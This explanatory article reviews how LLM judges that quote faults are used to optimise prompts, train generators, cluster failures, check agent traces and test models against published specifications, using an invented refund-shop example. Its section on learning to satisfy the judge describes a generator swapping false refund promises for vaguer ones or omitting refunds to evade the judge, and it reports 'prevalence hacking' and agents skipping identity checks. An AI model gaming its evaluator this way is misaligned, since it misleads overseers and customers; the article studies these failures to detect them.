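The system runs two prompts on the same examples to find out how they differ. It sorts the examples by whether only the first prompt succeeded, only the second, both or neither. A model then suggests patterns, and a statistical test removes those that could easily be due to chance. For the shop, a remaining pattern might be that the new prompt fails when a customer asks about postage. This feedback is free text about many outputs, not a list of quoted faults.

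These are the results with Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 |
| MIPROv2 (searches for prompts using scores) | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 |
| GRPO (trains the model on scores) | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 |
| GEPA (rewrites prompts from written feedback) | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 |
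| Feedback Descent | 60.0 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 90.9 |

On every benchmark, both methods that use written feedback beat both methods that use only scores. The methods also differ in how they search, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the written feedback alone.

### Does text show which way to go?

The theoretical argument for Feedback Descent is that a score shows only whether a change helped, while text can also suggest what to change next. Lee, Boen and Finn compare this to knowing the slope of a hill instead of only the height at each point. Their proof makes four assumptions:

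- Quality changes smoothly as the prompt changes.
- The hill has no false peaks, so any prompt that falls short of the best has a slope to follow.
- The feedback points in the right direction on average.
- The random error in the feedback is limited in proportion to the slope.

Under these assumptions, each step multiplies the expected distance from the best possible quality by at most

1 − μα² ÷ (L(α² + σ²))

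Here L limits how abruptly the slope can change, μ describes how steep it must be when quality is far from the best, α is the strength of the feedback in the right direction, and σ is the noise in that feedback. If α and σ are both 1 and μ is a tenth of L, the factor is 0.95 and the distance halves within 14 steps. The formula doesn't include d, the number of things that could be changed.

Trying prompts at random is far slower. After N attempts, the expected distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), where d is the number of independent things to change. If d is 20, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many attempts.

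This comparison overstates the advantage of text, because a method with only scores doesn't have to search at random. It can make a small change and keep it if the score rises. According to the paper's analysis, learning the slope one dimension at a time multiplies the work by d, so the factor in this example would be 20 instead of 1,000.

The assumptions are also unrealistic for prompts, because a change as small as adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Lee, Boen and Finn acknowledge that the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee results on real text.

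Their direct test of written feedback used molecules rather than prompts. The system proposed molecules that might bind to six proteins, and the feedback included chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds. The average score was 9.91 with the full feedback, 8.17 when the model learned only whether the new molecule was better, and 7.81 when the explanations were about other molecules. The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, but it included facts the model may not have known, and a critique of a customer reply might not include such facts.

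### Wrong feedback can improve a prompt

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback on prompts works like a slope. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. If feedback does work like a slope, feedback based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse, so they ran some trials with deliberately wrong answer keys.

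Incorrect answer keys caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. The comparisons with 30 runs per method had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. The comparisons that tested each new prompt before accepting it had only five runs per method and a 12% chance of detecting a large effect, so they are very weak evidence. Even after 100 rounds with consistently wrong answers, the prompts did not cause the model to give those answers.

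This is probably because the feedback mostly produced general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish. A model can think of such advice even when the answer key is wrong, because it doesn't need to know exactly what went wrong in one puzzle.

One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles owed its success to a false statement, that the puzzles always have definite answers. The puzzles ask which people are telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". Given three answers of "unknown", a critic model's feedback wrongly marked all three people as telling the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The next round of feedback generalised this mistake into the statement that ended up in the prompt.

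This instruction raised accuracy because Claude answered "unknown" too often and was usually wrong when it did. When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with this instruction had a clear effect on accuracy. They call this "prevalence hacking" because the prompt gains accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Feedback based on the real answers led to milder advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", which was more accurate but less effective.

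The shop could make the same mistake. If 95% of the customers who complain are entitled to a refund, a prompt that says "always grant a refund" could raise the pass rate while wrongly refunding the other 5%. The shop should test new prompts separately on rare cases, even if the average improves.

The experiments on molecules and puzzles don't necessarily conflict. Accurate feedback matters most when it contains something the model couldn't have guessed. The model couldn't have guessed the refund time, so a judge that quoted "within 24 hours" but misstated the policy could still ruin the prompt.

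### Learning to satisfy the judge

A generator trained to have fewer faults quoted may learn to avoid what the judge recognises rather than the faults themselves. For example, it could change a refund promise from "within 24 hours" to "before you know it", which is just as misleading but harder to compare with a policy stated in working days. It could also stop mentioning refunds. A system like Text2Grad would lower the reward for a false promise but not for a missing one, unless the judge also rewards good phrases or penalises omissions.

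The training experiments described here don't measure this kind of evasion directly, but some show related problems. When Luo and colleagues asked a model for answers that would be praised as concise, short answers earned the praise, training on them made the next answers shorter, and the training became unstable. Answers grew steadily longer once the researchers removed comments about length.

In the same study, the model trained on GPT-5 nano's scores eventually got higher scores from that judge than the model trained on its comments, although the two were about equally accurate. The difference may come more from learning what that judge scores highly than from any real improvement. This is evidence about training on scores and doesn't show that training on quoted faults would be safer.

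The choice of judge also affected the revisions in *EvoIdeator*. Feedback from DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the number of requirements a proposal met by an average of 1.97, compared with 1.16 for feedback from Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the model had adapted to the style of DeepSeek models because one of them supplied its training feedback. If DeepSeek-V3.2 also did the scoring, as it did in the main test, it may simply have favoured proposals that followed its own feedback.

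To check for evasion, the shop could take complaints that used to produce false promises and have an expert read the new replies, especially those in which the judge quotes no faults. If vague promises have replaced the false ones, the generator has learned to evade the judge. A second judge from another developer could help, provided that the shop never uses its output for training. The shop should also keep a separate label for each piece of required content, so that the generator is penalized as much for leaving out the refund as for getting it wrong.

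## What do quoted faults show about why a system fails?

One false refund promise could be an accident. If the judge quotes one in every fifth reply, something in the system is probably producing them, and the shop has to find out what before it can choose a remedy. It can start by looking at faults from many replies together:

1. Collect the judge's lists of faults for a few hundred replies.
2. Group the faults that are alike.
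3. Name each group and count the replies it affects.
4. Read examples from the largest and most serious groups.
5. Do the same for another version of the system and compare the counts.

Here is an invented example. The shop has two versions of its prompt and runs both on the same 200 complaints. The judge lists these faults, with the usual MQM penalties:

| Fault | Penalty | Version A | Version B |
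|---|---|---|---|
| False refund promise (R2) | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Missing deadline (R1) | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Blaming the customer (R3) | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| **Mean penalty per reply** | | **1.35** | **1.35** |

The mean scores are identical, so they give the shop no basis for choosing between the versions. The fault counts suggest that version A needs the correct refund time and version B needs a reminder about the deadline. The shop could also try combining A's wording about returns with B's wording about refunds.

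A checklist with a pass/fail label for each requirement would have produced the same table. The quotes become useful when someone reads the 40 entries under R2. Perhaps 31 promise the money within a day and the other nine promise a free replacement, which the policy doesn't grant. A count of failures under R2 would hide the difference between these two problems. The missing deadlines have no quotes, so the shop would have to look for a pattern in the complaints.

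Grouping faults by requirement works only for faults that someone wrote a requirement for. Grouping them by the quoted words is unreliable, because the same false promise can be worded as "within 24 hours" or "by this time tomorrow". Many tools therefore group faults by the judge's explanations. For example, Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters* describes a product that groups failed agent runs by how similar the judge's reasons are in meaning. But a fault with a wrong explanation can end up in the wrong group.

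### Tools that group faults automatically

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) starts with outputs that have already failed some test. A judge receives the request, a correct answer, the system's output and sometimes the documents the system retrieved, then describes the most important issue in one or two sentences. A model then sorts these descriptions into groups, one at a time, to build a report. If a description fits an existing group, the model adds one to that group's count. Otherwise it starts a new group with a name and description.

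The judge names only one issue per output, so it might report the kettle reply's false promise but leave out the blame and the missing deadline. This is fine for finding the worst problems but not for counting how often each requirement fails.

To test the judge, the researchers described the issues in 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets, skipping outputs with more than one issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then checked whether the judge's description matched the human one. GPT-4o's descriptions matched 66.3% of the time, and those from Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, matched 68.7% of the time. The match rate for the smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, was 30.7%. GPT-4o's match rate ranged from 94.1% on turning pizza orders into a structured format to 19.0% on questions from lifestyle forums.

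Grouping the issues was harder, as Chirkova and colleagues found when they compared the model's groups with their own using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real issues and 0.73 on synthetic ones, which the researchers made by having a model reword a fixed list of issues many times. The real issues were harder partly because about a third of the descriptions were already wrong before grouping. People can also reasonably group the same issues in different ways. For example, in the pizza orders, the annotator separated "wrong topping" from "wrong variables", while the model put both under "Entity Mislabeling".

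Having a model sort all the descriptions at once is simpler than having it sort them one at a time, but it worked much worse on large sets. GPT-4o sorted 100 synthetic issues perfectly this way, but the index fell to 0.05 on 1,000.

In CLEAR, an open-source package from IBM Research, the judge scores each output and writes a critique that can raise more than one issue (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, *CLEAR*, 2026). A model summarises the critiques, finds recurring issues in batches of summaries, and matches every critique to one or more of those issues. The user sees how common each issue is and can click through to the outputs where it occurs.

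On TechQA, a set of technical support questions, CLEAR found issues in 48.1% of Mixtral-8x7B's answers and 23.4% of Phi-4's. Mixtral often left out relevant links or references. The judge flagged more answers for misusing the source document when it was given criteria for the task, but without them it reported problems the criteria didn't list, such as answers that ended abruptly.

Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR and rated it 4.33 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.25 for saving time. These ratings don't show whether the issues CLEAR reported were real or its counts were correct. Yehudai and colleagues don't compare CLEAR's issues with an expert's analysis of the same outputs.

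Of the three tools, only Evalet is built around quotes. In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) have a judge extract every fragment of an output that bears on a criterion, label what the fragment does, rate it as positive or negative, and give a reason. In their example, a model explains T cells to a young child and describes them "shooting their special microscopic guns". The judge labels this fragment as personification under the engagement criterion and as war imagery under age appropriateness.

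Evalet groups the labels rather than the quotes, so it puts a fragment about "giant armored tanks" with the one about guns. A program converts each label into numbers that represent its meaning, places similar labels close together on a map, and finds the clusters, which a model then names. This works only if the labels are general enough. Kim and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet because most of the models they tried wrote labels tied to the topic of the text, which made different outputs hard to compare.

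On 402 machine-written passages in which people had marked errors, a judge that looked for faulty fragments first had a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 0.902, counting by sentence. A judge that gave a score first and picked out fragments afterwards had almost the same precision (0.615) but lower recall (0.843), so looking for fragments first seems to help a judge miss fewer errors. But every passage in the test had at least three errors that most annotators agreed on, so precision would probably be lower on cleaner texts.

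### Does quoting make the judge easier to check?

| Tool | What the judge returns for each output | Does it quote? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge | One described issue | No | Two thirds of descriptions match a person's |
| CLEAR | A critique and a score | No | Ratings from 12 users |
| Evalet | Fragments with labels, ratings and reasons | Yes | Comparison with marked errors, study with 10 users |

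Suppose a report lists 50 replies under "unrealistic promises". If the judge only described the issue, someone checking the report has to open each reply and work out which promise the judge flagged. If the judge quoted each promise, the checker can read the 50 phrases in a column and easily spot a false alarm such as "in 5 to 10 working days".

Kim and colleagues ran a related test with ten people who had worked on projects with language models. Each person reviewed a judge's evaluations of 100 short horror stories and 100 advertisements. For one set they used Evalet's separate verdicts on fragments, and for the other an overall score and justification for each text. They found an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's evaluations using the separate verdicts, and 2.3 using the overall scores and justifications. Several said the separate verdicts made it easier to notice when the judge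 had treated similar fragments differently.

The results for diagnosing the generator were less clear. With fragments, people found 2.7 problems with the texts, compared with 3.6 with overall justifications, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more confident that they could act on the problems they found with fragments (5.1 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But some said they lost sight of broader features, such as a story's structure.

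When participants tried to correct the judge by giving it examples, fragments from Evalet corrected slightly more test cases than examples from the other interface for advertisements (77.0% against 72.7%), but fewer for horror stories (24.9% against 37.7%). In Evalet, participants had to use the whole fragment as an example, even if only a few words in it mattered, while the other interface let them select the exact words.

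The study doesn't isolate the effect of quoting, because the interface with overall justifications also highlighted relevant fragments in each text. However, that interface didn't give a separate label, verdict and reason for each fragment. The advantage in checking the judge therefore seems to come more from linking each alleged fault to specific words than from showing those words.

### Checking what an agent did

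An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a booking system. Its trace is the record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. When a fault in a trace is an action rather than a phrase, a judge can cite the step where it happened.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that gets its requirements from the agent's instructions. A model lists the explicit rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent). Other rules come from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The model also predicts which steps the task will need. Judges then compare the trace with the rules and predicted steps, and report violations with reasons and scores.

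In one trace, an airline customer with seven reservations wants to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, so τ²-bench, a test that mostly checks the final state of the database, gives it a perfect result. AgentPex finds that the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. It also flags the agent's remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", because the agent isn't supposed to give opinions. Finally, it reports that the agent never checked that the cancellations had worked. This last fault is weaker than one based on a written rule because it depends on steps that AgentPex predicted.

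Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 traces in which it got a perfect result. Across all of Claude's traces, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing text and calling a tool in the same message. These may do the customer no harm, so how often a fault occurs doesn't show how much it matters.

Across all 424 traces, three models had similar overall results but quite different faults:

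| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the right outcome | 41.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| AgentPex's overall score | 57.6 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Message and tool call together | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Customer's identity not checked | 0 | 0 | 7 |

An airline might forgive hundreds of badly timed messages before it forgave seven account changes without an identity check. (The outcomes are similar partly because Sharma and colleagues chose traces so that about 35% would succeed, so the first row doesn't show that the models are equally capable.)

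There is little evidence that the violations AgentPex reports are real. The researchers checked 13 of them by hand, all from one of the three customer-service domains and all about what the agent wrote, and found no false alarms. With so few checks, the true share of false alarms could still be about 20%. They also checked only two evaluations that had reported no violation, so we know almost nothing about how many violations AgentPex misses.

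AgentPex can also count one mistake several times. The rule against writing and calling a tool together could appear both in the list of rules about messages and in the list about the order of steps. One invented booking number could break a rule about tool inputs, make the agent depart from the predicted plan and leave the database in the wrong state. Sharma and colleagues suggest merging overlapping rules and tracing related violations to a single mistake, but AgentPex doesn't do this yet.

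Definitions can also change during counting. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for agents in a retail test. The researchers derived five families of rules from 94 failures and wrote down the definitions before counting violations in all 359 runs. Ordinary programs checked the runs and returned "unknown" instead of a pass when evidence was missing. Even so, a review showed that one rule needed an exception for exchanging an item for an identical one, and the researchers had to replace the earlier results. The count also included the failures used to derive the rules, so it doesn't show how common the violations would be in new runs.

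### Checking models against published specifications

Some AI developers publish specifications of how their models should behave. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that when a model violates its specification in public, outsiders often can't tell whether the violation is an isolated incident or part of a larger problem. Counting violations across many conversations could help them tell.

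*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judge returned "true" or "false" for whether a response followed a rule, with an explanation and a confidence level. When a model from each developer judged that developer's models against the developer's specification, it rated 82% of responses as compliant for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

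OpenAI's own test, published in March 2026, uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of its specification (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The results by section show where a model is weak, but they can't show much about any one rule because each clause has only two or three prompts.

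Neither test asks the judge to quote the response. *Constitutional Adherence*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing, describes another scoring method, which rates each conversation from −3 to +3 on how well the model followed the document that sets out its intended values.

Other tools do cite passages. Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, searches transcripts for any behaviour the user describes. By default, its judge returns "match" or "no match" and an explanation with citations that link to the transcript. Docent can then group the results and keep dividing the groups until each is specific enough to act on. A user could give Docent a rule from a published specification and get a list of cited violations, though its accuracy at this would need testing. In Anthropic's Petri, one model runs test conversations with another, and a judge scores the transcripts. According to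 the technology site HackerNoon, the judge extracts highlights and citations before writing its analysis.

Ahmed and colleagues' results show why someone needs to read the evidence behind a low score. The judges' explanations showed that the models were far from ignoring people in danger, even though most did badly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm. In one example, the judges failed the models for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule requires a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it. Training the models to score better on this rule could have made them less helpful in an emergency.

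### Correcting the counts

The size of a group depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the generator's. Suppose the judge quotes 60 false refund promises, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4. Half of the quotes, or 30, are real faults. Those 30 are only 40% of the real ones, so the replies contain about 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75. In general,

real faults ≈ quoted faults × precision ÷ recall

At the precision (0.607) and recall (0.902) measured for Evalet, 60 flagged sentences would imply about 40 faulty ones in total (60 × 0.607 ÷ 0.902). If precision and recall are equal, the false alarms and missed faults cancel out, so the count is right even if half of the quotes are wrong.

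The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of precision and recall it uses. If an expert checks 20 of the 60 quotes and finds 10 real faults, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Even if the recall of 0.4 were exactly right, the corrected count could range from about 41 to 109. Estimating recall takes more work than estimating precision, because the expert has to read whole replies, including those in which the judge found nothing.

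The count for each kind of fault also needs its own correction. In the invented example, suppose the judge's precision equals its recall for false promises and for blame, but its precision is 0.8 and its recall 0.4 for missing deadlines. The real number of missing deadlines is then twice the count, or 20 for version A and 80 for version B. The mean penalty rises to 1.60 for A and 2.35 for B. The two versions looked equally good only because the judge overlooked many missing deadlines.

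Comparing versions is harder still, because the judge's precision changes when the generator improves. Suppose the judge finds 30 of 75 false promises in the old version's replies and also raises 30 false alarms. A new version makes only 25 false promises. The judge finds 10 of them and, if it still raises 30 false alarms, quotes 40 faults. The number of quoted faults has then fallen by only a third, although false promises have fallen by two thirds. Applying the old precision of 0.5 and the old recall of 0.4 would give an estimate of 50 false promises, twice the true number. The shop should therefore have an expert check a new sample of quotes for each version, preferably without knowing which version wrote the replies.

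### From symptom to cause

Even a perfect count shows only where failures appear. The quote "within 24 hours" could have any of these causes:

- The prompt doesn't give the refund time, so the generator guesses.
- The prompt includes old replies as examples, and they promise refunds within 24 hours.
- The system retrieves last year's refund policy.
- Customers ask for their money within a day, and the generator agrees to please them.
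- The policy has changed, and the judge is using an outdated specification.

In the last case, the replies are right and the judge is wrong. The quoted words are the same in every case, so grouping more of them won't show which case applies.

Chirkova and colleagues give an example of a judge describing a symptom instead of a cause. One system's answer was incomplete because it reached its length limit. The annotator identified the length limit as the issue, but GPT-4o wrote that the answer was an incomplete overview compared with the correct one. Both descriptions are true, but only the annotator's would lead a developer to raise the limit. A developer relying on GPT-4o's description might have prompted for more thorough answers, which would have reached the limit even sooner.

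The judge did better when it was given more of the system's work. In another case, a system linked the Mexican president Felipe Calderón to Nicaragua. GPT-4o had the documents the system had retrieved, and correctly traced the error to a broken sentence in one of them. When an agent fails, the cause may lie outside the model. Transluce says its tool Docent can reveal corrupted tasks and problems in the software around an agent. The shop could likewise give its judge the prompt and the retrieved policy along with each reply, though the judge's explanation would still be a hypothesis.

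To test a hypothesis, the shop has to change the suspected cause and count the faults again. If it suspects the old example replies, it can remove them, change nothing else, and run the new prompt on the same 200 complaints. It should also rerun the old prompt, because the generator may write different replies each time. If the old prompt now produces 38 false promises and the new one produces 5, the examples were probably responsible for most of them. If the new prompt produces 36, the shop should look for another cause. If it had also updated the policy document, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

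The other groups also need to be recounted, because the old examples may have led the generator to mention the deadline. A final run on new complaints would test whether the fix works beyond the first 200.

Researchers often publish diagnoses without testing them by trying a fix. Yehudai and colleagues found that Mixtral often made calculation errors on school mathematics problems, and suggest giving it a calculator or training it on worked reasoning. They don't report trying either, so it isn't known how many errors came from arithmetic and how many from misunderstanding the problem. When Chirkova and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, they added a case study in which using the judge's reports substantially improved the systems' performance.
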